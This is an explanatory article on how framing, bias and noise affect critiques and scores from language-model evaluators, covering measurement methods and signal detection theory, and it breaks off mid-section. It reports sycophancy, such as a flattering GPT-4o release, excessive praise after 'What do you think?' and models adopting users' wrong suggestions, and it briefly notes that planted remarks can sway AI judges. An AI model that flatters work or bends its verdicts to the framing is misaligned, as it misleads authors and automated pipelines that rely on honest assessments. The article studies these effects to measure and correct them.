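# Extracting valid criticism from feedback by biased evaluators

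## What a critique contains and where bias enters

Feedback on a piece of work depends on both the work and the circumstances of the request. This is true of human reviewers and of large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. People now ask LLMs to find fault with essays, computer code and scientific papers. An LLM often responds differently to "what is wrong with this report?" than to "what do you think of my report?", even when the report is the same. Some of the criticism therefore comes from the report and some from the wording of the request, and the reader has to tell them apart.

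The evaluator is whoever or whatever judges the work, here usually a language model. The critique is the evaluator's full written response. Framing is any wording or context in the request that doesn't change the work itself, such as the author's name, a hint of what the user hopes to hear, or a question about faults instead of merits.

A model can act as a critic, writing comments for a person who decides what to do with them, or as a judge, returning a result that another program can act on. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) lists the possible outputs of a judge: a score, a label, a ranking, a preference or a written rationale. Setting up a judge takes little more than a written instruction. The simplest form described in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the judge one piece of work and asks for step-by-step reasoning followed by a score from 1 to 10. Other forms show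 the judge two candidates and ask for the better one, or supply a reference answer for comparison. The same model can fill both roles, and institutions already use models this way at scale. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) report in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* that the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence ran AI reviews on all 22,977 main-track submissions to its 2026 meeting.

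### Claims, severity, tone and verdict

A claim is one checkable criticism of one part of the work. Severity is how much weight the evaluator gives a claim, from a passing remark to a fatal objection. Tone is how warm or cold the language is, and the verdict is the overall conclusion, often a score or a recommendation to accept or reject.

In an invented example, a two-page proposal argues that a town library should open on Sundays because visits went up during a trial. The trial ran in July, and the proposal compares it with the previous January. Page two gives the cost of extra staff. The first row below shows a critique written in response to a plain request, and each later row shows how a framing could change one part of that critique and leave the others alone.

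| Part that changes | Framing | Critique |
|---|---|---|
| None | A plain request for an assessment | "The proposal compares July with January, so the rise in visits may be seasonal. This weakens the main argument. 6/10." |
| Claims | The user demands every possible fault | "The proposal compares July with January, so the rise in visits may be seasonal. This weakens the main argument. It also omits staff costs. 6/10." |
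| Severity | The user mentions that this is a first draft | "The proposal compares July with January, so the rise in visits may be seasonal. This is a minor point. 6/10." |
| Tone | The user mentions that the writer is nervous | "It was a pleasure to read this. The proposal compares July with January, so the rise in visits may be seasonal. This weakens the main argument. 6/10." |
| Verdict | The user mentions that a colleague gave it 8 | "The proposal compares July with January, so the rise in visits may be seasonal. This weakens the main argument. 8/10." |

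Real framings will usually change several parts of a critique at once, but some parts are easier for a reader to check than others. A reader can turn to page two and see that the complaint about staff costs is false, but can't determine from the proposal whether it deserves a 6 or an 8.

Experiments confirm that a critique's presentation can change while its substance stays the same. Liu, Tomori and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback as an Interface*, asked models to score translations out of 100 and comment on them. A second model then rewrote each comment under instructions to keep the score, the main issue and the recommendation while changing the tone, the layout or the amount of detail. One comment criticised a translation for weakening a German sentence's claim that heart disease kills more people "than all others combined" to "more than any other single factor". The long and short versions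 of that comment both gave 75/100 and asked for the same repair. Presentation still affected the revised translations, which averaged 83.30 on an automatic quality measure after short comments and 80.67 after long ones.

The tone of a comment can also fail to match its verdict without anyone intending it. *Beyond Score Accuracy* (2026) compared instructors' comments on student work with comments by language models. More than 80% of the models' comments were positive in tone, and the tone hardly varied with the student's grade, so a student could infer almost nothing about the grade from how friendly a comment was.

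A more troublesome problem is that a correct score is poor evidence that the criticisms beneath it are the right ones. In *Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers*, Preiss and Yang (2026) had models review 98 health-research papers that specialists had already graded from 1 to 4, and put a suggested grade in the request, much as the user with the helpful colleague does above. The models did not simply copy the suggestion, and their final grade matched it in only 31.89% of cases. When the suggestion was the specialists' own grade, it brought many inflated grades down to the right level. But the reviews in those corrected cases covered only about 24% of the weaknesses the specialists had named, compared with about 20% where the grade stayed too high.

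Kim and colleagues make the same point about AI reviewers, which have mostly been evaluated by whether their verdicts match human ones. Two reviews can recommend the same decision but name entirely different problems. Kim and colleagues instead rate each criticism separately, first for correctness, then for significance if it is correct, and then for the evidence behind it if it has at least some significance. This order makes sense because it is meaningless to rate the significance of a false claim.

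### Bias and noise

Bias is error that goes in the same direction each time under given conditions, while noise is unwanted variation between judgments of the same work. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-authors Sibony and Sunstein made the contrast widely known in their book *Noise* (2021). *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, an extract from the book, describes teams of five friends at a shooting arcade who each fire one shot with their team's shared rifle. The biased team's shots land close together but away from the bull's-eye, so an onlooker could guess where a sixth shot would land. A noisy team's shots land all over the target, which makes the next one hard to predict.

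The two kinds of error add up in a simple way. Suppose a report deserves 6 out of 10 and an evaluator gives it 7, 8, 8 and 9 on four occasions. The errors are 1, 2, 2 and 3. Their average, 2, is the bias. Around that average the errors deviate by −1, 0, 0 and 1, and the mean of the squared deviations, 0.5, is the noise variance. The mean of the squared errors themselves is (1 + 4 + 4 + 9)/4 = 4.5, which is 2² + 0.5. This is no accident of the numbers. Write each error as *b* + *d*, where *b* is the average error and *d* the deviation from it. The square is *b*² + 2*bd* + *d*², and the middle term vanishes on averaging because the deviations sum to zero. Hence:

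**mean squared error = bias² + noise variance**

A unit of noise does the same damage to accuracy as a unit of bias, but noise is easier to detect. Anyone can see that the four scores run from 7 to 9, but only someone who knows that the report deserves a 6 can see that they are too high. An organisation can therefore run a "noise audit" without knowing the correct answer, by giving the same case to many of its staff and looking at the spread. Nesterak, in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, cites the book's example of an insurance company whose executives expected their underwriters to differ by about 10%, while the audit found a difference of about 55%. Measuring bias requires a correct answer to compare against, and the usual standard, human judgment, is also noisy. *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning* found enough noise in the answer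 keys of two reasoning tests to change the measured performance of systems like ChatGPT.

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein divide noise further, in a scheme that *Precision in the Face of Noise* (Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes, 2024) summarises for cancer doctors. Level noise is a consistent difference between judges, as when one doctor always draws larger tumour outlines than another. Pattern noise is a difference in how judges respond to particular cases. The squares of level noise and pattern noise add up to the square of the total. Occasion noise is the part of pattern noise that comes from passing circumstances such as fatigue. All three have counterparts in language models. One model may score everything a point lower than another (level noise), or score statistics more strictly and prose more leniently (pattern noise). A model may also answer the same request differently on a second try, because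 it picks its words partly at random (occasion noise).

The effect of a request's wording on a score can count as bias or noise, depending on which requests are measured. Suppose three wordings shift a model's score by +2, 0 and −2. A company that sends the first wording with every submission gets scores that are always 2 points too high. This is pure bias, and it contributes 4 to the mean squared error. Now suppose that thousands of users write their own requests and a third of them use each wording. The average shift is zero, so there is no bias across all users, but the variance of the shifts, (4 + 0 + 4)/3 or about 2.7, is noise. In general, the average shift over the wordings in use counts as bias, and the variance of the shifts adds to the noise. For an individual user who always asks in the same hopeful way, the error is still a bias. Noise can also arise without chance. *Assessing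 judges' use and awareness of cognitive heuristic decision-making* takes up Gilhooly and Sleeman's observation that two judges with different fixed rules produce noise although neither does anything at random.

Putting the same request to a model five times tests only run-to-run variation, so getting the same complaint each time doesn't show that the complaint is sound. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) reports a pilot in which a judge scored 20 answers twice and gave each answer the same score both times. The reliability coefficient was 1.000, as it would be for a bad judge that always repeated its scores. Each deployment of a judge uses one wording and inherits any bias that wording introduces, so Zhu recommends varying the wording deliberately. *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) gives the general rule in a mathematical model where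 each evaluator has a bias it shares with others, a lasting bias of its own, and new random error in every judgment. Averaging reduces independent errors but not shared ones, so averaging five answers to the same request doesn't remove the bias introduced by its wording.

### Why a model may lean towards praise

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear, and it comes partly from training. Developers rate a model's answers and adjust the model to make highly rated answers more likely. Some of these ratings reflect what people approve of. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of its GPT‑4o model that flattered users so noticeably that the company began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that a new training signal, the thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks of ChatGPT users, probably contributed.

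*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can make a model more sycophantic. In RLHF, a second model learns to predict human preferences, and its predictions serve as the reward. If answers that endorse a user's mistake receive more reward on average than answers that correct it, even light training makes endorsement more common. In the paper's tests of public reward models, endorsement received the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of questions where the user had hinted at a wrong answer. An author who is visibly proud of a weak report is in much the same position as a user who hints at a wrong answer.

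Human preferences may be only mildly at fault. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of human choices between answers. People chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and the margin was often widest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. The paper also found other sources of pressure. For example, placing a matching profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points across 14 models. The lean towards praise is therefore real but uneven, and its size has to be measured in each case.

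### A report of 100 passages

Suppose a report has 100 passages, and careful checking has shown that 20 contain a flaw and 80 are sound. One model reads the same text three times, each time under a different framing. In the flattering framing, the user says they spent months on the report, are proud of it and hope the model will like it. In the neutral framing, the user asks for an assessment without mentioning the author. In the harsh framing, the user says a careless rival produced the report and asks the model to expose everything wrong with it. For each passage, the model either objects or does not.

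A longer list under the harsh framing could contain more of the 20 flaws, more complaints about the 80 sound passages, or both, so the two kinds of objection need separate counts.

Two kinds of user rely on these critiques. The first is a person revising the report, who needs to know which passages to change and why. The claims matter most to this person, and the verdict hardly matters. A false objection takes time to check, or leads the writer to spoil a good passage if they trust it, while a flaw the model misses stays in the report. The writer can check the text, ask again in different words, and discard half the objections. Tone also matters, since a discouraged writer may stop reading.

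The second user is an automated pipeline that accepts or rejects reports by the thousand. It acts on the verdict, usually under one fixed wording, and often no person reads the claims. Whether a constant bias hurts it depends on the rule it applies. Arbuzov shows that shifting every score by the same amount does not affect a rule that takes the best ten of each batch, but causes a pass mark set in advance to let through too many or too few. The pipeline's operators could correct for this by moving the mark if they knew the size of the bias. They would also have to decide whether accepting a flawed report is worse than rejecting a sound one.

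## How much framing changes a model's critique

The flattering and harsh readings of the 100-passage report would probably differ, but the size of the difference depends on the model, the wording and the kind of judgment. Yes-or-no questions give the clearest measurements, because a consistent model must answer yes to one of two opposite questions about a text and no to the other. Written feedback is closer to what an author receives but harder to measure. In both cases, a difference between two framings is hard to interpret without knowing how much the answers vary when the wording stays the same.

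### Opposite questions about the same text

In *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 14 LLM judges pairs of questions such as "Is this response toxic?" and "Is this response non-toxic?" A judge that says yes to one should say no to the other. The judges checked 1,000 answers for truth, 1,000 texts for toxicity, 1,000 sentences for grammar, and 300 responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get a model to break its safety rules.

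Inconsistency is the percentage of pairs on which a judge contradicts itself by answering yes to both questions or no to both. Acquiescence bias is a tendency to answer yes whatever the question. Hwang and colleagues calculate it from the share of yes answers across both forms of the question, and centre the score so that a positive value means a tendency to agree and a negative value a tendency to reject.

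Suppose a judge answers 100 pairs and gives inconsistent answers on six, answering yes twice in four of them and no twice in the other two. Its inconsistency is 6%. The 94 consistent pairs contain one yes each and the four double-yes pairs contain two each, so 102 of the 200 answers, or 51%, are yes. A consistent judge would answer yes half the time, so this one has a bias of one percentage point towards agreement.

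These are the results for seven of the 14 judges:

| Judge | Average inconsistency (%) | Acquiescence bias (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 5.69 | −0.83 |
| GPT-5 | 5.77 | −1.38 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 7.00 | +2.19 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 7.89 | +2.41 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 23.69 | +2.18 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 59.51 | −18.22 |
| LLaMA 3.2 1B | 66.29 | +0.19 |

Of the two smallest models in the table, Qwen 2.5 3B leans heavily towards no. LLaMA 3.2 1B contradicts itself even more often, but across the four tasks it answers yes to both questions in a pair about as often as it answers no to both. Random answers would produce an inconsistency of 50%, and a judge that overlooked the "non-" in "non-toxic" would reach 100%, so some of these failures may come from misreading a negation. Larger models can also be inconsistent. Qwen 2.5 14B contradicted itself on 70.9% of the toxicity pairs, while the 7B model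 from the same family did so on 5.7%.

All four LLaMA models leaned towards agreement and all four OpenAI models towards rejection, while the Qwen models were mixed. If these leanings carry over to criticism, a LLaMA model would make a few extra complaints when asked "Is this passage flawed?", and an OpenAI model would make a few extra when asked "Is this passage sound?" Asking both questions and averaging the answers would cancel a constant lean. But the larger models' leanings are small, and newer models have superseded all 14 judges, so the direction for any current model needs to be tested afresh.

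The later benchmark *Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) covers more realistic framings, though only in open models of moderate size. It tests nine models on 54,756 questions about 756 fixed cases in law, medicine, finance and robotics. Some of the questions include a slanted premise. In one case, a person wants to sue a shop chain, and the right label for the problem is "courts". A slanted question mentions the person's dissatisfaction with the shop and then asks whether this is a "consumer" problem. Models with high average accuracy scored close to zero on a stricter measure, which credits a case only if the model answers every version correctly.

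Near-zero strict accuracy doesn't require a strong framing effect. Each case has around 60 yes-or-no versions, and a model that got each version right 95% of the time, with independent errors, would get all 60 right in only about 5% of cases (0.95 to the power of 60).

Sometimes framing has almost no effect. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) tests whether emotional details about an applicant change models' decisions in lending, medical triage and academic appeals, where explicit rules make those details irrelevant. The effect, measured as the difference between two proportions (Cohen's *h*), was 0.003, compared with 0.3 to 0.8 in typical experiments on people. Near an even split, 0.003 is a change of about 0.15 percentage points and 0.3 is a change of about 15. This result may not apply to critiques, because explicit rules leave little room for emotional wording to change a decision, but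 an instruction to assess a report leaves the standard largely open.

The material under review can also contain framing. In *Comparing the Framing Effect in Humans and LLMs on Naturally Occurring Texts*, Lior, Nacchace and Stanovsky (2025) reframed 1,000 real texts more positively or negatively. The responses of all eleven models shifted much as human readers' did (correlations of at least 0.52), and positive reframing shifted both groups' responses more than negative reframing did. An author who describes weak results optimistically may therefore influence the evaluator even when the request is neutral.

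### Feedback on the user's own work

The standard experiment on sycophantic feedback comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), in which Sharma and colleagues asked AI assistants to comment on arguments, poems and solutions to mathematics problems. Some requests were plain, while others added that the user had written the text, liked it or disliked it. A second model compared each comment on these other requests with the comment on the plain request and picked the more positive one. Comments were more positive when the user said they had written or liked the text, and less positive when the user said they disliked it. Those assistants are long obsolete, but later researchers have kept the design.

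One weakness of the design is that it measures how positive a comment is but not how positive it should be. *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) compares the praise a model gives with the praise that is warranted. An LLM marks which sentences of a response contain praise and how strong it is, and the strengths add up to the observed praise, *P*. A formula estimates the warranted praise, *W*, which rises with how far the quality of the user's contribution exceeds what one would expect from that user. For example, solving an addition problem warrants more praise for a five-year-old than for an engineer. The excess praise is max(0, *P* − *W*), so a response that praises too little scores zero.

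Two of the researchers labelled 1,000 responses as appropriate or excessive and used some of them to fit the formula. On the rest, the measure ranked an excessive response above an acceptable one about 92% of the time, compared with 70% for GPT-5.4 when it judged the conversation directly. Two experienced schoolteachers who saw only a definition of praise agreed moderately well with the researchers (an average kappa of 0.454, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so the line between warm and excessive is partly a matter of taste.

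Adding "What do you think?" after a user's contribution made excessive praise more common in four models. Half of the 13,200 test interactions included the question and half ended with the contribution. With the question, the share of responses containing excessive praise rose from 7.1% to 15.2% for GPT-5.4, from 10.0% to 13.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 20.4% to 37.7% for Qwen3 30B and from 29.1% to 35.6% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. With 6,600 interactions on each side, random variation between calls is very unlikely to explain gaps of this size. Claude's increase also didn't come from praising more often, because it praised slightly less often when asked, but more of its praise was excessive.

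Subject matter made an even larger difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 praised excessively in 0.3% of responses about chemistry and 41.9% of responses about moral reasoning, which has no answer key. Most reports that people want criticised are closer to moral reasoning in this respect. The amount of praise also depended only weakly on merit. For GPT-5.4, warranted praise rose from 0.04 in the lowest tenth of interactions to 8.12 in the highest, while observed praise rose only from 0.43 to 1.87.

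Newer models show the same general tendency. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) includes models behind the leading consumer chat products of September 2026, such as GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. When people already leaned one way on a decision, every model gave more considerations for their leaning than against it, and the imbalance did not trend upward over time. This is weaker evidence than a measure of excess because some of those people were presumably leaning the right way. Advice on decisions also differs from criticism of written work.

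In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) applied the positivity measure from 2023 to two small, older models and tested several ways to remove the lean. The "reflective" system prompt asks the model to avoid being overly agreeable and to point out errors gently. The "assertive" prompt tells it to put truthfulness above the user's approval. A third remedy, activation steering, adds a fixed set of numbers to the model's internal state. The researchers derived these numbers by comparing that state with and without a user's wrong suggestion. As a control, they also set 1,000 randomly chosen weights, out of billions, to zero, which should have no particular effect.

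| Condition | Llama-3.1-8B: positivity of feedback | Qwen2.5-7B: positivity of feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 49.4 | 42.2 |
| Reflective prompt | 25.3 | 29.1 |
| Assertive prompt | 34.9 | 21.4 |
| Activation steering | 45.7 | 49.8 |
| Random weights set to zero | 54.5 | 45.9 |

The prompts lowered positivity by 13 to 24 points. Steering lowered it by 3.7 points in one model and raised it by 7.6 in the other, not much more than the random control's 5.1 and 3.7 points. The researchers built the steering from factual questions, and its failure here fits their suspicion that giving in on facts and flattering a user's work have different causes.

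A model that condemned everything would score very well on this measure, so less positive feedback isn't necessarily better. The reflective prompt also lowered Llama's accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, from 57.0% to 35.9%. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad tested newer models only on factual questions, and there too a resistant model might resist every suggestion. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggested answer 21% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 78%. When a credible source made the suggestion, the rates were 27% and 98%.

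### Run-to-run variation as a baseline

The random control moved a score by five points without any change of wording, so all these numbers call for caution. Repeating identical requests gives a similar baseline. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports ten identical runs of four judges on three benchmarks. Verdicts on single items flipped at rates ranging from 0.13% for Claude Haiku to between 5% and 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5's 5.77% inconsistency under opposite questions would be strong evidence of framing if GPT-5 were as steady as Haiku, but could be ordinary variation if it were as unsteady as Sonnet 4.5. The tasks differ, so neither figure is the right baseline for GPT-5, and Hwang and colleagues report no repeats of their own.

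In *Review Arcade*, Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026) measured both kinds of variation on the same papers. They had six models review each of 984 papers under five prompts. The papers had been submitted to ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions for the main computational linguistics conferences. The shortest prompt just asks for a review, and the longest describes a strict senior reviewer at length. Four open-weight models reviewed every paper three times under each prompt. For each run, the researchers calculated the average gap between the model's overall score, on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average score from human reviewers.

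Repeating a run changed this average gap by around 0.02, while changing the prompt changed it by up to around 0.25. Scores for single papers varied more between repeats. In 40.5% of cases, at least one of the three identical runs gave a different score, and in 22.1% the three scores spanned more than half a point.

Both findings can be true because averaging shrinks independent errors but not shared ones, such as a prompt's harshness. If each score varies by about half a point from run to run, the average over 984 papers varies by only 0.5/√984, or about 0.016. A conference should therefore consider how its choice of prompt shifts scores overall. But an author who rewords a request and gets a 3.5 instead of a 3 has almost no evidence that the wording caused the change.

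The five prompts also differ in more than framing. One demands whole numbers, and another allows half points and mentions an acceptance rate of 25–30%, so some of the 0.25 reflects different scoring instructions. Two prompts come closest to differing only in framing. Both use the same conference guidelines, but one adds the strict senior reviewer and a warning against inflated scores. With this addition, the share of papers whose scores differed between repeated runs fell from 56.4% to 16.9% for GPT-OSS-120B but rose from 8.8% to 27.2% for Llama-3.3-70B. A baseline measured under one wording may therefore be wrong for another. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini have no baseline because the researchers ran them only once.

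In another experiment by Hatzel and colleagues, a model made ten rounds of cosmetic edits to each paper in response to AI reviews, and 36% of the papers ended with a higher score. But when the same reviewer rescored the unedited papers, 27% scored higher and 28% scored lower, so most of the apparent improvements would have happened without any editing.

In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) found apparent wording effects that disappeared in the same way. They imagine two judges who each choose answer A half the time. The first chooses at random under every wording. The second always chooses A under half the wordings and always B under the others. Only the second depends on wording, but someone who asks each question only once or twice can easily confuse the two. If the first judge answers twice under each of two wordings, the number of A answers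 will differ between the wordings five times in eight by chance.

The usual way to measure wording effects is to ask under several wordings, note how often each wording produces each verdict, and calculate how far these frequencies stray from their average. With few repeats the result is too high, even if wording has no effect. Feng and colleagues work out by how much:

**expected excess = (*K* − 1)/(2*KR*) × *U***

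Here *K* is the number of wordings, *R* is the number of repeats of each, and *U* is the chance that two identical calls disagree. The 2 accounts for showing each pair of answers in both orders.

As a check, they labelled identical prompts as if they were different wordings, so the true effect was zero. With two repeats, the usual measure still showed an effect of 0.0406 for a Qwen model. Subtracting the excess brought it to −0.0053, which is zero apart from sampling error. With genuinely different wordings on LLMBar, a set of paired answers to instructions, the estimate for Qwen fell from 0.0718 to 0.0065, so about nine-tenths of the apparent effect was run-to-run variation. The correction can also change which judge looks less sensitive to wording. On another set of items, Qwen seemed more sensitive than Gemma 3, at 0.0251 against 0.0193, but after correction Qwen's figure fell to 0.0052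 and Gemma's only to 0.0177.

Reducing a model's randomness can make its output depend more on wording. Feng and colleagues lowered Qwen's temperature from 1 to 0. Temperature controls how often a model picks something other than its most likely next word, and at 0 the model nearly always picks the most likely one. The chance that two identical calls disagreed fell from 0.354 to 0.006, but the corrected wording effect rose from 0.011 to 0.054. The usual measure stayed at 0.0546 because the fall in random variation offset the rise in dependence on wording.

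Setting a model's temperature to 0 can exaggerate the effect of framing. Suppose a model choosing between A and B picks A 60% of the time under one wording and 40% of the time under another. At temperature 0, it always picks A under the first wording and B under the second. Repeated runs then agree perfectly, but the answer depends entirely on the wording. Hwang and colleagues set the temperature to 0 wherever a model allowed it, though some newer models no longer offer the setting. This makes random variation a less likely explanation of their results, but it may also have exaggerated the framing effect that an ordinary user would see.

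### A test for one request

A reader can apply the same reasoning to a single report with 15 requests. The first step is to write three versions of the request, such as the flattering, neutral and harsh ones described earlier, and ask for a score out of 10 in each. The second is to send each version five times, always in a new conversation with any memory feature switched off, so that earlier answers can't influence later ones. Here are invented results for two evaluators:

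| Evaluator | Flattering | Neutral | Harsh |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7, 7, 8, 6, 7 (average 7) | 6, 7, 6, 5, 6 (average 6) | 5, 6, 5, 4, 5 (average 5) |
| B | 7, 5, 9, 6, 6 (average 6.6) | 4, 8, 6, 5, 7 (average 6) | 5, 7, 3, 6, 6 (average 5.4) |

Someone who sent each request to evaluator B only once would have seen 7, 4 and 5, and might have concluded that flattery is worth three points. The repeats suggest otherwise. The calculation compares the spread of the three averages with the spread that run-to-run variation would produce by itself:

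**framing variance ≈ variance of the averages − (variance within a framing)/*R***

For A, the averages 7, 6 and 5 have a sample variance of 1 (dividing by one less than the number of values). The scores within each framing have a variance of 0.5, which gives 0.1 when divided by the five repeats. Subtracting this from 1 leaves a framing variance of about 0.9. Its square root is 0.95, so a change of framing typically moves A's score by about a point. For B, the averages have a variance of 0.36. The variance within a framing averages about 2.37, which gives 0.47 when divided by five, and subtracting this from 0.36 leaves −0.11. A true variance can't be negative, so the sensible reading is that B's run-to-run variation is more than enough to explain the differences between framings.

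A rough significance test multiplies the variance of the averages by the number of repeats and divides by the variance within a framing. The result is 10 for A and about 0.8 for B. With three framings and five repeats, this ratio would exceed 3.9 about one time in 20 if framing had no effect, provided the scores vary in a roughly bell-shaped way. B could still have a framing effect too small for 15 requests to reveal, and more repeats would narrow the range. A's result holds for these three wordings and this version of the model, so a second flattering request in different words is worth trying before blaming flattery in general.

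A writer who cares more about the claims than the score can make a similar comparison by hand, counting how many claims from one neutral critique reappear, in any wording, in a second neutral critique and how many reappear in a harsh one. If six in ten reappear in each, the four missing from the harsh critique are not evidence that the framing changed the model's assessment of them. Claims that appear in most of the harsh critiques but none of the neutral ones are likely products of the framing, or else real flaws that the neutral request was too mild to bring out.

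## Separating the ability to see flaws from the readiness to report them

Signal detection theory helps decide whether the extra complaints in an evaluator's harsh critiques mostly identify real flaws or result from the wording. Psychologists use the theory to study how people detect faint sights and sounds. It measures separately how well an observer can tell a signal from the background and how ready the observer is to report one. Applying it to criticism requires a piece of work whose flaws are known, such as the 100-passage report.

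### Evidence and a threshold

Suppose that for each passage the evaluator arrives at a single number, the evidence, for how flawed the passage seems. Flawed passages get higher numbers on average, but the two groups overlap, because a subtle flaw can look harmless and an unusual but sound argument can look wrong. The basic theory assumes that the evidence in each group follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) and that both curves have the same spread. The evaluator objects whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold. This gives four possible outcomes:

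| | Evaluator objects | Evaluator does not object |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed passage | Hit | Miss |
| Sound passage | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The hit rate, *H*, is the share of flawed passages that an evaluator objects to, and the false-alarm rate, *FA*, is the share of sound passages that the evaluator objects to. Lowering the threshold for objecting raises both.

Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the averages of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, *c*, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. A negative *c* means the evaluator objects on weak evidence, and a positive *c* means it needs strong evidence.

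We can't observe the curves directly, but we can calculate both quantities from *H* and *FA*. The calculation uses the function z(*p*), which gives the point on a standard bell curve with a share *p* of the area to its left, measured in standard deviations from the average. Half the area lies to the left of the average, so z(0.5) = 0. Other values are z(0.8) = 0.84, z(0.2) = −0.84 and z(0.95) = 1.64. Spreadsheets provide this function as NORM.S.INV.

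Put the zero of the evidence scale at the midpoint, so that flawed passages average d′/2, sound passages average −d′/2 and the threshold is at *c*. The average flawed passage is then d′/2 − *c* above the threshold, which means that z(*H*) = d′/2 − *c*. By the same reasoning, z(*FA*) = −d′/2 − *c*. Subtracting one equation from the other leaves d′, and adding them leaves −2*c*:

**d′ = z(*H*) − z(*FA*)**

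***c* = −½[z(*H*) + z(*FA*)]**

Here are invented results for the three framings of the 100-passage report, which has 20 flawed passages and 80 sound ones:

| Framing | Hits | False alarms | d′ | *c* | Accuracy on equal numbers of flawed and sound passages | Accuracy on this report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | 10 (50%) | 4 (5%) | 1.64 | +0.82 | 72.5% | 86% |
| Neutral | 16 (80%) | 16 (20%) | 1.68 | 0 | 80% | 80% |
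| Harsh | 19 (95%) | 38 (48%) | 1.70 | −0.80 | 73.5% | 61% |

Sensitivity is practically the same in all three rows, so the model tells flawed passages from sound ones equally well, and only its readiness to object changes. Under the harsh framing, it reports three more real flaws and makes 22 more false complaints than under the neutral framing.

Accuracy hides differences in how readily an evaluator objects. When half the passages are flawed, the two slanted framings are almost equally accurate, although one misses half the flaws and the other objects to nearly half the sound passages. On the report itself, the flattering framing is the most accurate of the three, but only because most passages are sound. An evaluator that never objected would score 80% there, the same as the neutral framing.

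Real models can also have similar accuracy but make opposite errors. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, compared two models on a test of whether an AI agent should use a software tool. Gemma 2 9B averaged 65% accuracy across cases that needed the tool and cases that didn't, and Phi-3.5-mini averaged 64%. But Gemma rarely used the tool even when it should have, while Phi used it in most cases, including many where it shouldn't have.

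Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, found something similar with ten newer models, which were given the right answers to difficult exam questions and marked other answers as correct or incorrect. Average accuracy was 96.5%. With a minimal instruction, 81.3% of the models' errors were wrong answers marked as correct. With a long, detailed instruction, this fell to 52.4%. Accuracy barely changed, so anyone checking only accuracy would have missed that the longer instruction made the models stricter.

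### Whether wording moves the threshold in practice

In the invented results, framing changes *c* but not d′. Experiments on language models come fairly close to this pattern. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, tested 13 models on safe and unsafe requests while varying the system prompt, the standing instruction that comes before a user's message. Here an unsafe request corresponds to a flawed passage, and a refusal corresponds to an objection. The average *c* was 0.30 when the system prompt gave priority to refusing and 0.55 when it gave priority to answering, with all 13 models shifting in the same direction.

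The prompt also affected d′, which averaged 2.46 under prompts that favoured answering and 2.25 under prompts that asked for supporting evidence. This gap was nearly as large as the one in *c*, but the direction of the gaps in d′ varied from model to model. The choice of prompt accounted for about 29% of the variance in *c* that other factors left unexplained, and about 8% of that in d′. More detailed prompts made models more willing to refuse but did not reliably help them tell safe requests from unsafe ones.

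Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, tried a manipulation that should move the threshold (*c*) but not sensitivity (d′). Small open models judged whether German texts were written by a person or an AI, after reading that either 20% or 80% of the texts were by AI. Some models gave nearly every text the same answer whatever the stated share, so *c* had no room to shift. In the 14 comparisons without this problem, *c* shifted reliably every time, while d′ shifted reliably in three. The average shift in d′ across all 14 was 0.10.

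The two slanted framings in the example move *c* by about the same amount in opposite directions, but real framings need not be symmetrical. In *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), judges read a planted remark about the work. On four of five datasets, a remark that the work had failed overturned more correct verdicts than a matching remark that it had succeeded. Asserting a problem also had much more effect than a request to check for one. A user who wants criticism without many false alarms should therefore ask whether the statistics are sound rather than say they are wrong.

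### How accounts of checking affect an evaluator

When one model checks another's work, it often also receives an account of how the other model produced and verified that work. The account is a form of framing, because it doesn't change the answer. A reassuring account might make the evaluator accept the answer too easily, or make it more suspicious by giving it more statements to doubt. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested both possibilities.

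They built 19 tasks from real restaurant reviews. In one task, a user wants an affordable French restaurant in Nashville with good food and service. The evaluator sees four candidates, seven review excerpts and an assistant's recommendation, and has to accept or reject the recommendation. A correct recommendation meets every requirement, and a flawed recommendation fails exactly one. The excerpts always include evidence of the flaw, such as a complaint about an "$80 substandard meal for two".

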